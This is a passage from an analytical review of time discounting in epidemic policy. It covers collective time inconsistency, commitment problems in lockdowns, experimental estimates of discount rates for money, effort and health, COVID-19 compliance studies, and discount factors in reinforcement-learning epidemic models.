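So far the inconsistency has come from present bias. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that a group can be inconsistent even if all its members discount exponentially. In its example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 a day and Patience has one of 0.8, and they choose the option with the larger total discounted utility. Ten units each today is worth 20 in total, and fifteen units each tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the fifteen, but when the day comes they take the ten.

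This happens because averaging different constant rates produces a falling rate, as described earlier. Suppose half a population discounts at 0.1% a day and half at 2%, and a closure costs everyone 1 unit of wellbeing when it happens and brings them 1.4 units sixty days later. Six months in advance, the average discounted cost is 0.43 and the average discounted benefit is 0.56, so the government plans the closure. On the day, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 0.87, so the government cancels it, because the impatient half now gives much more weight to the cost.

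Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. If members of a group discount at different rates, no method of combining their preferences can meet all three of these conditions:

- the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do
- no single member dictates the result
- the group's choices are consistent over time

A planner who uses a compromise rate can still reject a policy that everyone wants. Suppose Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8, and they appoint a planner with a discount factor of 0.65. Consider a policy that gives each of them 41 units today, takes 130 tomorrow and gives 100 the day after. Constantine values it at 41 − 65 + 25 = 1 and Patience at 41 − 104 + 64 = 1, so both want it. The planner values it at 41 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −1.25 and rejects it.

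This result is a problem for a planner who is more patient than everyone else. If the most patient person discounts at 0.1% a day, every member of the public would see a restriction that costs 1 unit now and brings 1.02 units in sixty days as a net loss, yet a planner who does not discount would impose it. Defenders of the two-rate view have to accept this, or argue, as Caplin and Leahy do, that the preferences of people's future selves should also count.

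Voting does not solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that majority votes over plans can cycle, with one plan beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports laboratory experiments in which subjects chose for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed a present bias, and less than 2% were consistent over time. A government that acts in a present-biased way may therefore be adding up its citizens' preferences accurately.

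A government can avoid changing its mind if it gives up time invariance, the property that preferences do not depend on the calendar date. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates this property from time consistency. The two go together for one person with a constant rate, but not for a group. In the closure example, the government could keep using the weights it calculated six months earlier, 0.56 for the benefit and 0.43 for the cost. It would then go ahead, but another government facing the same choice for the first time that day would not.

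Requiring general agreement for any change has a similar effect. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, find that a group's plans are not time-consistent but are "renegotiation proof", meaning that no change will win everyone's consent. On the day of the closure, the impatient half wants to cancel because it values the benefit at only 0.42, but the patient half would refuse because it values the benefit at 1.32.

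### Governments that tighten their own lockdowns

New York's governor ordered residents to stay at home from 22 March 2020 until 19 April, then extended the order to 29 April and again to 15 May. *Pandemic Lockdown* (Moser and Yared, 2020) cites this case in explaining how the timing of decisions can lead a government to break its plan, even if it and everyone it represents share one constant discount rate. In each period of the model, firms first buy inputs that they cannot return, such as a restaurant's food or an airline's maintenance. The government then decides what share of the workforce to lock down, and production follows.

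Output is A × x^0.4 × ℓ^0.6, where x is firms' investment in inputs, ℓ is labour and A is productivity. If the government announces in advance that it will cut labour by 10%, firms buy 10% fewer inputs, and output and wages both fall by 10%. If it makes the same cut after firms have bought their inputs, output and wages fall by only 6.1%, and the owners bear the rest of the loss.

A government that cares mainly about workers is therefore tempted to impose a stricter lockdown than it promised. Firms expect this and invest less, so the economy shrinks more than under the best plan. The government is tempted only because it gives workers more weight than owners. If workers owned the firms, they would bear the owners' losses too, and the government would have no reason to depart from its plan.

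This is the opposite of the stay-at-home example, where the person breaks the plan by being less cautious. A present-biased public needs a rule that keeps a restriction in place, such as a fixed two-week term, whereas Moser and Yared recommend an upper limit on how strict a lockdown can be, which varies with the state of the epidemic. A lower limit is unnecessary in their model, because a government that would gain by loosening a lockdown unexpectedly would have gained more by announcing the change in advance, as firms would then have invested more. They compare their proposal to a rule that Florida's governor announced in September 2020, which stopped local authorities from cutting restaurant capacity below 50%.

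An upper limit on lockdowns could prevent a government from responding to bad news, such as evidence that the disease is deadlier than expected. Moser and Yared show that some limit helps even if the rule cannot specify in advance how to respond to such news. It should be loose enough to rule out only the most extreme lockdowns, which in their model the government would never choose if it could commit to its future policy. They also note that political pressure to favour the economy over later health could make lockdowns too lax, which would work against the effect they describe.

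To estimate the size of the problem, they simulate an epidemic with a discount rate of 3% a year and a vaccine that arrives after one year. Output in the first year is 32.0% below normal if the government can commit and 42.1% below normal if it cannot, so the failure to commit reduces output by 14.9%. The stricter lockdown without commitment also saves lives, but too few to justify the cost. They assume that 5.8% of infected people die, which is far above most later estimates for COVID-19 and makes strict lockdowns look more attractive.

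In the abstract, Moser and Yared write that the output loss from lack of commitment is greater at higher discount rates, and the abstract of the journal version by Moser and Yared (2022) repeats this. Their simulations show the reverse:

| Discount rate | Output loss with commitment | Output loss without commitment | Reduction in output due to lack of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 35.9% | 45.6% | 15.1% |
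| Baseline, 3% a year | 32.0% | 42.1% | 14.9% |
| Double the baseline | 28.2% | 38.8% | 14.7% |

According to the paper's text, a government that cares more about the future sees a larger benefit in preventing infections, and so has more reason to break its promise. The abstract would be correct if the loss were measured in percentage points of normal output, because the gap between the two middle columns widens from 9.7 to 10.6 points. But that measure would contradict the abstract's claim that the loss is greater when the government places a higher value on life. Either way, a fourfold increase in the discount rate changes the loss from broken promises by less than one percentage point.

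## What the evidence on individual time preference shows

Planners can use people's own discount rate to predict behaviour or to judge policy. Most measurements of that rate come from experiments in which people choose between sums of money at different dates. These experiments clearly show that people want substantial compensation for waiting. They are much weaker evidence of how people discount wellbeing, because people may prefer earlier money for several reasons besides caring less about their future wellbeing.

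### How experimenters measure discounting

In the usual task, a subject chooses between money today and a slightly larger amount later, and the experimenter varies the later amount to find when the subject agrees to wait. Suppose someone takes $100 today over $102 in a month but would wait for $104. Their discount rate is between 2% and 4% a month, or between 27% and 60% a year when compounded. Experimenters can avoid this range by asking for the exact sum that would make waiting worthwhile, as Thaler did. They can also ask people to rate or price each option separately. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, note that a delay affects answers much less when people judge one option alone than when they compare options with different dates. The comparison may draw their attention to the delay.

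A test for present bias measures how much a person discounts for a delay that starts today and for an equal delay that starts later. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger 2013) describes the standard version. Suppose a subject values $40 today the same as $50 in a month, and $45 in a month the same as $50 in two months. A month's delay then reduces the value by 20% if it starts today and by 10% if it starts in a month. In the beta-delta model, delta is 0.9 a month and beta is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

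These calculations treat a dollar as a unit of utility that the subject enjoys on the day it arrives. They rest on the discounted-utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937 but did not offer as a guide to policy. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) quotes him as writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

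### The size of the measured rates

Frederick and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found "spectacular variation" in the results, even within single studies. They attributed this partly to differences in method and partly to the assumption that one rate governs all of a person's choices. They also distinguished time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a later outcome, from time preference, which is a preference for having utility sooner. Someone who doubts that a payment will arrive discounts it even if they have no time preference. Experiments measure time discounting, but a planner who wants to know how much people care about later wellbeing needs their time preference.

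Matousek and colleagues pooled 927 estimates from 56 studies, which used delays from a week to fifty years. The mean discount rate was 80% a year and the median 37%. The estimates ranged from −40% to 1,370%.

Matousek and colleagues think the mean published discount rate is too high because researchers tend to leave out results that make no sense. Suppose the true rate is 30% a year and an imprecise experiment could produce anything from −40% to 100% by chance. A researcher who gets −40% will probably distrust the result and not publish it, but one who gets 100% has less reason to doubt it. The published average then exceeds the true rate, and the least precise studies exaggerate it most. In the data, less precise estimates do tend to be higher. Four methods of correcting for this give a mean of 15%, 25%, 28% or 33%. Matousek and colleagues prefer 33%, which comes from the smallest correction.

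The same pattern could arise without any missing results. Many experiments are designed to detect rates near zero, so they may measure low rates more precisely than high ones. Many also offer only larger sums for waiting, so participants cannot show a negative rate. Only 539 of the 927 estimates came with a standard error, the usual measure of precision, and Matousek and colleagues had to approximate the rest. When they inferred precision from sample size, the corrected mean was 63%.

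A rate of 33% a year is about 0.08% a day, close to the 0.1% a day implied by the medians in Michaillat and Saez. The experimental literature therefore fairly consistently supports a rate of about this size for discounting money.

Laboratory experiments also find higher discount rates than field experiments, and students are less patient than mixed samples of the population. People discount losses less than gains, and health more than money. Hypothetical payments give much the same results as real ones, which is reassuring because studies of health usually have to use hypothetical outcomes. But 87% of the estimates concern money, so the pooled average is weak evidence about how people discount anything else.

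### Why a rate for money is not a rate for wellbeing

People who can borrow and save should not let impatience decide most choices between money now and money later. Suppose someone can borrow at 20% a year and earn 3% on savings, and an experimenter offers $100 today or $130 in a year. Even a very impatient person should take the $130, because they can borrow $100 to spend today, repay $120 in a year and keep the other $10. If the later sum is $102, even a very patient person should take the $100 and save it, because they will have $103 in a year. Only later sums between $103 and $120 can reveal anything about the person's patience.

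Most subjects evidently do not reason this way, or they would rarely show a rate of 37%. In an experiment cited by Augenblick and colleagues, Coller and Williams explained the argument to subjects and told them the market interest rates, but this changed their choices only a little. Some people cannot borrow at all, so their answers may reflect a shortage of cash this month. Others may consider the prize separately from the rest of their finances. Frederick and colleagues think this plausible, since few people have a detailed spending plan that they could revise after every offer. Ericson and Laibson list as an unsolved problem why people demand such high returns on money when impatience is supposed to concern what they consume.

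Most studies calculate discount rates by assuming that the second $100 of a prize pleases people as much as the first. It may please them less if they consider the prize separately from the rest of their money, and the calculation then overstates how much they discount future pleasure. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $137 in a year. The usual calculation gives a discount rate of 37%. If pleasure grows with the square root of the prize, $137 is only 17% more pleasant than $100, so the person discounts pleasure at 17%. The correction is negligible for someone who adds the prize to a lifetime's wealth, because $37 then hardly changes the value of an extra dollar.

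To allow for this, some experimenters use convex time budgets, in which subjects can divide a sum between two dates instead of choosing one. Subjects who get the same utility from every dollar put the whole sum on the date that offers the better deal, while those who get less utility from each extra dollar divide it. By varying the interest rate, the experimenter can estimate both how fast the utility of extra dollars falls and how much the subject discounts.

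Doubt about whether later payments will arrive also raises the measured discount rate. Thaler wondered in 1981 whether subjects would "believe they would get paid in five years". In *Estimating Discount Factors within a Random Utility Theoretic Framework* (2008), Andrew Meyer describes someone who discounts at a constant rate but thinks there is only a 70% chance that the experimenter will deliver any later payment. This person demands a large premium for any delay, however short, and so appears to discount at a very high rate over a month and a much lower one over ten years.

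Experiments that make the sooner payment uncertain as well support this explanation. Reddinger describes one by Keren and Roelofsma that used hypothetical money. When both payments were certain, 82% of subjects preferred $50 immediately to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks. When each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, 39% preferred the immediate $50 and 33% preferred the $50 in 26 weeks, so the extra preference for immediate payment almost disappeared.

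Uncertainty about survival can have a similar effect in real life. The economist John Rae observed in 1834 that sailors, soldiers and people in unhealthy places saved little, and that "war and pestilence" brought waste and luxury with them. During an epidemic, people may spend more because they are less sure of living to enjoy their savings. A planner should account for that risk directly, as with the chance of a vaccine, and not treat the spending as a sign that people care less about later wellbeing.

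Subjects may also find the calculations too hard. Valuing $100 in ten years requires compound interest, which few people can do in their heads. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether this difficulty explains why measured rates look hyperbolic. The pattern was strongest in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew stronger when the problems were more complicated. Most importantly, it appeared almost unchanged in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, such as working out how much of $100 is left after it shrinks by 1% a hundred times. Impatience cannot explain the pattern in these tasks, because nobody has to wait for anything.

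The table shows how either problem could make someone with a constant discount rate of 10% a year appear to discount hyperbolically. The middle column uses Meyer's 70% chance of payment. In the last column, the person is sure of payment but unsure of the arithmetic, so they state a value for a later $100 halfway between the correct answer and $70.

| Delay | Apparent yearly rate with a 70% chance of payment | Apparent yearly rate with answers halfway to $70 |
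|---|---|---|
| One month | 438% | 201% |
| One year | 45% | 22% |
| Five years | 17% | 8% |
| Ten years | 13% | 6% |

These rates are continuously compounded, like those calculated from Thaler's answers, and on that basis the person's true rate is 9.5% at every delay. Doubt about payment makes people look more impatient than they are at all delays. Uncertainty about the arithmetic makes them look too impatient over short delays and too patient over long ones, so a long-run rate from such an experiment is not necessarily closer to the true rate than a short-run one.

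In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber report that when an expert recommends waiting, people who worry about choosing badly are twice as likely as others to agree. Their first answers therefore seem to be guesses that they are willing to correct, and a planner who defers to the public would not want to copy the errors in them.

### Imperfect foresight

People who have difficulty picturing the future can behave as if they were impatient, even when no arithmetic is involved. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) gives the example of a driver who thinks a pothole ahead is small and realises too late that it is large. The driver did not brake because they misjudged the pothole's size, not because they cared less about an impact a few seconds away.

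In their model, people care equally about all dates but can only guess how good or bad a later event will be. The guess is right on average, but its error grows with the distance. People know this, so they combine the guess with what they know about similar events. Their average estimate of an event at delay t is

μ + D(t) × (u − μ)

where u is the event's true value, μ is the usual value of such events and D(t) is the weight people put on their own guess. This weight is

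D(t) = 1/(1 + noise at delay t/variation among such events)

with both the noise and the variation measured as variances. If the noise increases in proportion to the delay, D(t) becomes 1/(1 + αt), where α is the noise added per day divided by the variation among events. This is exactly the formula for hyperbolic discounting. When μ is zero, the average estimate is D(t) × u, and perfectly patient people behave as if they discounted hyperbolically.

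The model can predict too much care as well as too little when the usual value is not zero. Suppose an illness a hundred days from now will reduce wellbeing by 100 units, similar illnesses usually reduce it by 20, and α is 0.01 a day. The weight D is 0.5, so the average estimate is 60 and people take too little care. If the illness will reduce wellbeing by 20 and similar ones usually reduce it by 100, the average estimate is still 60, but people take too much care. Imperfect foresight therefore looks like impatience only when an event is more extreme than people are used to, as a new and dangerous epidemic often is.

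This account also predicts that people will change their plans, because they see an event more clearly as it approaches. But they would have no reason to bind themselves in advance, since their later choices would be better informed. The account predicts that people will look more patient when they have experience with the kind of choice or more time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite a consistent finding that monkeys seemed to discount rewards at 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly discounted at all in a similar task that resembled foraging.

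Gabaix and Laibson conclude that this kind of discounting should carry no weight in judging welfare, because it would disappear if people were fully informed. They regard it as operating alongside ordinary discounting and present bias. This creates a problem for epidemic policy, because a planner should respect at most time preference, which an experimenter who observes only choices can hardly distinguish from poor foresight.

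### Constant rates in large decisions

Evidence from outside the usual experiments points to lower rates. Meyer estimated discounting from a survey about ways of cleaning up the Minnesota River Basin, the payment options that lottery winners chose, and a published dataset. Using a formula that includes exponential discounting as a special case, Meyer found that hyperbolic and beta-delta versions did not fit any of the datasets better. Constant rates of 8% to 11% a year described all three, well below the 28.1% that Meyer cites from an experiment in Denmark by Harrison, Lau and Williams.

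These results weaken the claim that discount rates always fall with delay, but they do not show that people discount utility at 10%. Lottery winners can invest a lump sum, so by the borrowing and saving argument their choices should reflect the returns available to them. Meyer notes that the estimates agree with interest rates in capital markets. Lottery instalments and the recovery of a river also stretch over years, so a fall in the discount rate over the first few days or weeks, which matters most for a decision to skip a party, would be hard to see in such data.

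### Money against effort

Experiments can get closer to utility by replacing money with something that people experience on a known date. Augenblick and colleagues used tedious work, asking 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, to transcribe blurred Greek letters and complete rows in Tetris over several weeks. Each task took just under a minute. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week regardless of how they scheduled the tasks, so their choices affected only the timing of their work.

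In the first week, subjects divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, just before starting work, they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers, and only one of their decisions counted. Putting off one task meant doing between half a task and one and a half tasks later, depending on the exchange rate. Subjects could not save or borrow tasks, and they had to do ten of each kind every week, which removed the temptation to skip a session.

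In one experiment, subjects assigned about 9% more work to the earlier of two dates when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on that date itself. Their choices about cash showed virtually no present bias. When offered a free way to make one of their earlier plans more likely to take effect, 59% wanted it, mostly those whose work choices had been present-biased. Almost nobody would pay for it, in line with the low willingness to pay for commitment that Ericson and Laibson report.

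Recent reviews confirm the difference between money and other rewards. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and corrected for selective reporting. They estimated beta at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for effort lies between those for money and for consumption goods such as food. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and also found that the type of reward accounted for most of the differences between estimates, though it accounted for less after they corrected for selective reporting.

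In the earlier stay-at-home example, a day at home lowers wellbeing by 1 unit that day and raises it by 1.2 units two weeks later. The table shows whether a person would stay home under each estimate of beta, assuming the daily factor delta is close enough to 1 to ignore.

| Source of the estimate | Reward | Beta | Present value of 1.2 units in two weeks | Choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
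| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.938 | 1.13 | Stays in |
| Cheung and colleagues | Other rewards | 0.750 | 0.90 | Goes out |
| Imai and colleagues, as Reddinger reports them | Effort | 0.90 to 0.99 | 1.08 to 1.19 | Stays in |
| Reddinger | Effort, decision has a 10% chance of counting | 1.009 | 1.21 | Stays in |
| Reddinger | Effort, decision is certain to count | 0.581 | 0.70 | Goes out |

A model would predict more voluntary caution with a beta from money experiments than with one from experiments on food or other consumption. An evening with friends is more like consumption than like a cash payment, so a beta near 0.75 seems a better choice for predicting behaviour.

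The last two rows come from an experiment in which Reddinger asked people to divide 360 counting tasks between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after it. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. In most studies of this kind, a random draw decides which of many choices takes effect, so no single choice is sure to matter. Reddinger found no present bias under that procedure but a strong one when subjects knew that their choice would take effect immediately. If the finding holds up, many earlier experiments have underestimated present bias. Everyday decisions about distancing mostly resemble the choices that were certain to take effect.

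Short gaps between an experiment and its first payment may also hide present bias. *How Soon is Now?* notes that experimenters often delay the "immediate" payment slightly so that early and late payments are equally troublesome to collect. Imai and colleagues find that the length of this delay affects estimates of present bias for money.

Even a reversal in choices about work does not prove present bias, because people may postpone tasks when they wrongly expect to have more free time next week. An experiment by Gibson and co-authors separated the two explanations by telling people about their own past choices, which should change the behaviour of someone who is too optimistic but not of someone who is only present-biased. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause and were consistent with over-optimism. If over-optimism is common, a person who goes to a party on Saturday and resolves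 to stay in next week may be underestimating how many invitations next week will bring.

Effort experiments are thus better evidence about utility than money experiments, and together with the studies of other rewards they support a modest extra weight on the present. They provide less evidence about the constant factor delta. A design with a one-week gap cannot distinguish a rate of 5% a year, which lowers the weight of next week by 0.1%, from one of 33%, which lowers it by 0.5%. Even small errors in the subjects' answers would be larger than either effect.

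### Health

Since an epidemic model mainly discounts illness and death, choices about health seem the most direct evidence. Matousek and colleagues found that people were less patient about health than about money, and suggest this is because nobody can borrow or save health. In *Delay discounting of money and health outcomes, and adherence to policy guidelines* (2022), Krawiec, Mizak and colleagues found the same anomalies in choices about health and money. Polish students discounted four days of excellent health more steeply than fourteen days, just as they discounted small sums more steeply than large ones. They also discounted gains more steeply than losses for both money and health.

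In *Private and social time preference for health outcomes*, Mahboub-Ahari, Pourreza and colleagues (2019) interviewed a random sample in Tehran and analysed 606 questionnaires. Their questions were close to those an epidemic planner faces. They described a flu-like illness, with moderate pain and some trouble with everyday activities, that would come in two or three years. Respondents stated how many days of the same illness at a later date would be just as bad. For example, someone who considers ten days of illness in two years as bad as thirteen days in five and a half years has a discount rate of 7.8% a year. Across all the questions, the mean rate for people's own health was 5.8% a year and the median 4.9%.

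These figures are close to the 5% rate used in many epidemic models, but they are averages over different delays, and the rate fell steeply as the delay grew. The table gives the median rates for illness that would otherwise start in two years. The last column converts each rate into extra sick days, using the midpoint of each range of delays.

| Further delay | Median discount rate | Extra sick days that cancel out the delay |
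|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 7.7% a year | about 30% |
| 6 to 9 years | 4.5% a year | about 39% |
| 10 to 13 years | 3.4% a year | about 47% |

The delay more than triples, but the percentage of extra days rises only from 30% to 47%. Respondents seem to have reacted mainly to whether the illness came later, and much less to how much later. We would expect this if they found the long delays hard to judge, as Enke and colleagues argue people do with delayed money. The survey's headline rate would have been near 3% if it had asked only about the longest delays, and near 10% if it had asked only about the shortest. The survey deliberately excluded immediate illness, so it cannot reveal present bias.

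Some respondents preferred to have the illness sooner, which implies a negative discount rate. Matousek and colleagues find that such answers often come from questions about losses, and suggest that people may dread waiting for something unpleasant. Someone who wants to get the flu over with has a reason other than impatience to take fewer precautions.

The same respondents discounted other people's health at far higher rates, with a mean of 25.6% a year and a median of 20%, when asked about programmes that would save lives or about deaths in an air crash that could happen later. The rates depended heavily on the wording. For outcomes a few years away, the mean was 46.6% when the question was about saving 1,000 lives and 18.3% when it was about losing 10. A planner who wanted to defer to the public could get very different rates depending on whether the question described a vaccination campaign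 as saving lives or delaying deaths.

The gap between private and social rates is partly due to the questions. All the private questions described losses, so the closest comparison is with the social questions about losses, which gave an average rate of 15.0%. That is still two and a half times the private rate, though one set of questions was about days of illness and the other about deaths. Still, the survey does not fit Greene's suggestion, described earlier, that people care less about timing when the benefits go to others.

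Results from other countries vary too. Mahboub-Ahari and colleagues report that a study of Tanzania found a mean rate of 7% for both private and social health. Poulos and colleagues studied Ethiopia, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Mozambique, Uganda and Indonesia, and found median social rates from 15% in Mozambique to 20.1% in Ukraine. The researchers in Tanzania warned against applying their figures even to other African countries. A rate from a survey in one country is therefore weak support for using that rate in a model of another country's epidemic.

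### Whether impatience predicted caution during COVID-19

If measured discount rates capture how people weigh the future in general, they should help predict who took precautions in the pandemic. One would expect impatient people to have taken fewer, because distancing means giving up company now to protect their health later.

Krawiec and colleagues summarise two studies that link steeper discounting to less social distancing. Lloyd and colleagues (2021) found that people who discounted more steeply were less likely to keep their distance from others and felt less able to, but were no more likely to break lockdown rules by gathering in groups. Byrne and colleagues found that American adults who discounted steeply wore masks less and distanced less. Impatience may not explain these relationships, because someone short of money has good reason to take a smaller payment today over a larger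 one later, and may also have a job that cannot be done from home.

An Italian survey found the opposite. For *Effects of Individual Discount Rate and Uncertainty Perception on Compliance*, Calluso, Grande and colleagues (2021) questioned 353 people, 81% of them students, in May 2020, as the strictest phase of the first lockdown ended. Participants made 27 hypothetical choices, such as €10 now or €25 in seven days, from which the researchers calculated each person's k, the steepness of the hyperbolic curve. Choosing the €10 implies a k of at least 0.21 a day. Participants also reported how often they went out, wore masks and gloves, cleaned their hands and evaded the restrictions, and the researchers combined these answers into an index of contagion risk.

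Patient participants took more risks than impatient ones. The relationship was weak (coefficient −0.09) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If the coefficient is standardised, as seems likely from the paper's methods, differences in discounting account for less than 1% of the differences in risk-taking. Risk-taking was more strongly related to how dangerous people had thought the virus was before the lockdown (correlation −0.24). Among those who had been most worried, discounting made no difference. Calluso and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people in lockdown came to see protection from infection as an immediate gain, so impatient people chose it.

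The earlier example from Reluga's model showed that steep discounting can make it more worthwhile to postpone an infection. But when symptoms are delayed, discounting also weakens the incentive to avoid infection. With a k of 0.21, an illness that starts in five days counts for less than half as much as one that starts at once.

Krawiec and colleagues found no relationship between Polish students' discount rates and their attitudes to distancing, disinfection and masks. They collected their data between December 2020 and February 2021, during the country's second wave, and excluded everyone who failed their attention checks, which left 338 of 515 participants. Each person had eight discount rates, covering small and large gains and losses of money and of health. The 24 coefficients relating these rates to the three attitudes ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and Krawiec and colleagues report that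 every credible interval included zero. The interval printed for masks and large gains of money, −0.06 to −0.02, excludes zero, but this looks like a misprint because the estimate itself is −0.02.

Using eight related measures at once could hide a shared effect by dividing it among them. The coefficients for masks add up to about −0.11, which would mean that people who discount everything more steeply wear masks slightly less. The null result also applies to health discounting, because the discount rates for health predicted precautions no better than those for money.

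Differences in how the studies measured caution may explain some of the disagreement. Krawiec and colleagues asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how often they took each precaution, and people may have interpreted the scale differently. Byrne and colleagues asked for numbers, such as how many people the respondent had met without a mask or without keeping a distance. Krawiec and colleagues mention a study of medical treatment in which pill counts showed that steep discounters took fewer of their pills, although they did not report taking fewer. If the same happened in the pandemic, a questionnaire about attitudes would miss a real effect. People may also have exaggerated their compliance with compulsory government rules.

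The samples may matter as much. Wismans and colleagues found that students who discounted steeply reported more distancing and hygiene, while those who scored high on impulsivity as a personality trait reported less. Young people seldom became seriously ill with COVID-19, so their precautions largely protected others, and a task about their own money may be a poor measure of why they took them. The studies of students found either no effect or more precautions among steep discounters, whereas Byrne and colleagues found that American adults who discounted steeply took fewer.

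Modellers have little reason to use people's measured discount rates to predict how cautious they will be. The effects are small and inconsistent in direction, and perceived danger predicted behaviour better than discount rates did in the one study that reports both.

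## How far the rate changes the recommended epidemic policy

No one has established how people discount wellbeing, but the uncertainty matters only where a different rate would change the recommended policy. In an epidemic model, the rate applies to losses on three timescales. Most of the harm from illness and distancing occurs within a year or two, the years of life lost to deaths are spread over decades, and some other losses, such as lower earnings after a school closure, may not begin for a decade.

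### Costs within the epidemic

A cost half a year away has a weight of 0.985 at 3% a year and 0.975 at 5%. Yang and Qi (2023), in *The optimisation of public health emergency governance*, do not discount in their simulation of Chinese and American control policies because, they argue, a rate of 3% to 5% makes little difference within a year. They are right for costs of this kind. At 5% a year, a restriction that costs 100 units today is justified if it prevents a harm of more than 102.5 units six months from now.

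At a discount rate of 0.1% a day, harm six months away has a weight of 0.83, so it has to exceed 120 units to justify a loss of 100 units today. At 1% a day, the weight is 0.16 and the harm has to exceed 620 units. These figures exaggerate the effect on a whole policy because the burden of later distancing is discounted too. If the typical day of distancing comes a month before the typical infection it prevents, a rate of 0.1% a day shifts the balance by only 3%.

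The length of the epidemic usually affects the recommended policy more than the discount rate does. *Optimal non-pharmaceutical pandemic response strategies depend critically on time horizons and costs* (Nowak, Nascimento de Lima and Vardavas, 2023) models a planner who does not discount, knows when a vaccine will arrive and chooses how far to reduce transmission until then. Solving the model for 4,212 combinations of assumptions produced two kinds of plan. Under suppression, the planner keeps infections close to zero and lets them grow a little shortly before the vaccine arrives. Under mitigation, the planner accepts an epidemic that ends in herd immunity and restricts contact most around its peak.

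The planner moves towards mitigation when distancing is more burdensome or the vaccine takes longer to arrive. The switch is abrupt, so a slightly longer wait can turn a plan with few infections into one with many. But near the switch the two plans give similar total utility, so a planner who picks the wrong one loses little.

A rough calculation suggests how far discounting would move the switch. Suppose one person in 10,000 starts out infected, each case would infect 1.5 others, the illness lasts ten days and the vaccine arrives after 640 days. As in the model, c is the cost of distancing relative to infection. Holding infections level until the vaccine arrives costs 0.072c per ten days, or 4.6c in total. Doing nothing infects 58% of the population, half of them by about day 154, and costs 0.58. The last column gives the highest c at which holding infections level costs less than doing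 nothing.

| Discount rate and wait for a vaccine | Cost of holding infections level | Cost of doing nothing | Highest c that favours holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 640 days | 4.6c | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 5% a year, 640 days | 4.4c | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% a day, 640 days | 3.4c | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1% a day, 640 days | 0.72c | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| None, 320 days | 2.3c | 0.58 | 0.25 |

A higher discount rate makes the planner more willing to suppress the disease, because the costs of suppression continue throughout the period, whereas the infections it prevents would come in the first months. But even a rate of 1% a day moves the threshold for suppression less than halving the wait for the vaccine does.

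Complete short-sightedness has a different effect. The myopic planner described earlier, in the other paper by Nowak and colleagues, counts only current infections. With c at 0.025 and the same disease, that planner cuts the reproduction number from 1.5 to just 1.49 at the start, and to about 0.95 only once 1% of the population is infected, which is too late for suppression. Whenever suppression is the best plan, the myopic planner ends up with more infections, and the extra loss is greatest near the switch to mitigation.

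When mitigation is the best plan, a myopic planner can be more cautious than a far-sighted one. If the disease is very infectious and distancing is costly, the myopic planner imposes tighter restrictions once infections have climbed, relaxes them more slowly and ends with fewer people infected. But in one case, with c at 0.05 and a reproduction number of 3, the myopic planner restricts contact more throughout and still ends with more infections, because the far-sighted planner's epidemic reaches herd immunity sooner and then dies out.

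The discount rates that experimenters measure are too low to make a planner short-sighted in this sense. At 0.1% a day, an infection ten days from now still counts for 99% as much as one today.

### A discount factor chosen for computation

Some modellers use a discount factor for technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulation and learns which earn the most reward over time. A factor below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and helps the calculation settle on an answer.

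Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, trained two reinforcement learning programs on English data. Every ten days for 300 days, each program chose one of four levels of restriction, from none to full lockdown, to balance intensive care cases against social and economic costs. They varied the weight on the costs of restrictions but used a discount factor of 0.95 in every test, without giving a reason for that value.

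The same discount factor, 0.95, also represents two different rates. One program searches for the best intensive care occupancy thresholds for tightening restrictions and applies the factor every day, a rate of 5.1% a day. The other uses Q-learning to estimate the long-run value of each restriction at each level of occupancy. It applies the factor once every ten days, as Iannucci and colleagues point out, so its rate is 0.51% a day. Even the lower rate is about five times the 0.1% a day that the experimental literature suggests.

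| Days ahead | Weight in the threshold program | Weight in the Q-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

The difference matters because the modelled cost of a lockdown rises every day that it continues. With the middle of the three cost weights, a 30-day full lockdown costs 186,000 units, where one unit is one intensive care bed occupied for a day. Discounting by block reduces this to 173,000, while discounting by day, as the threshold program does, reduces it to 74,000, less than half the undiscounted cost.

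Q-learning earned a higher total reward than the threshold program at the two higher cost weights, and the two did about equally well at the lowest. Iannucci and colleagues attribute the difference to Q-learning's greater flexibility and faster search, but the different discount rates may also have contributed. The threshold program did not need discounting, because its sum covers only the next 100 days and is therefore finite.

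### The years of life that victims lose

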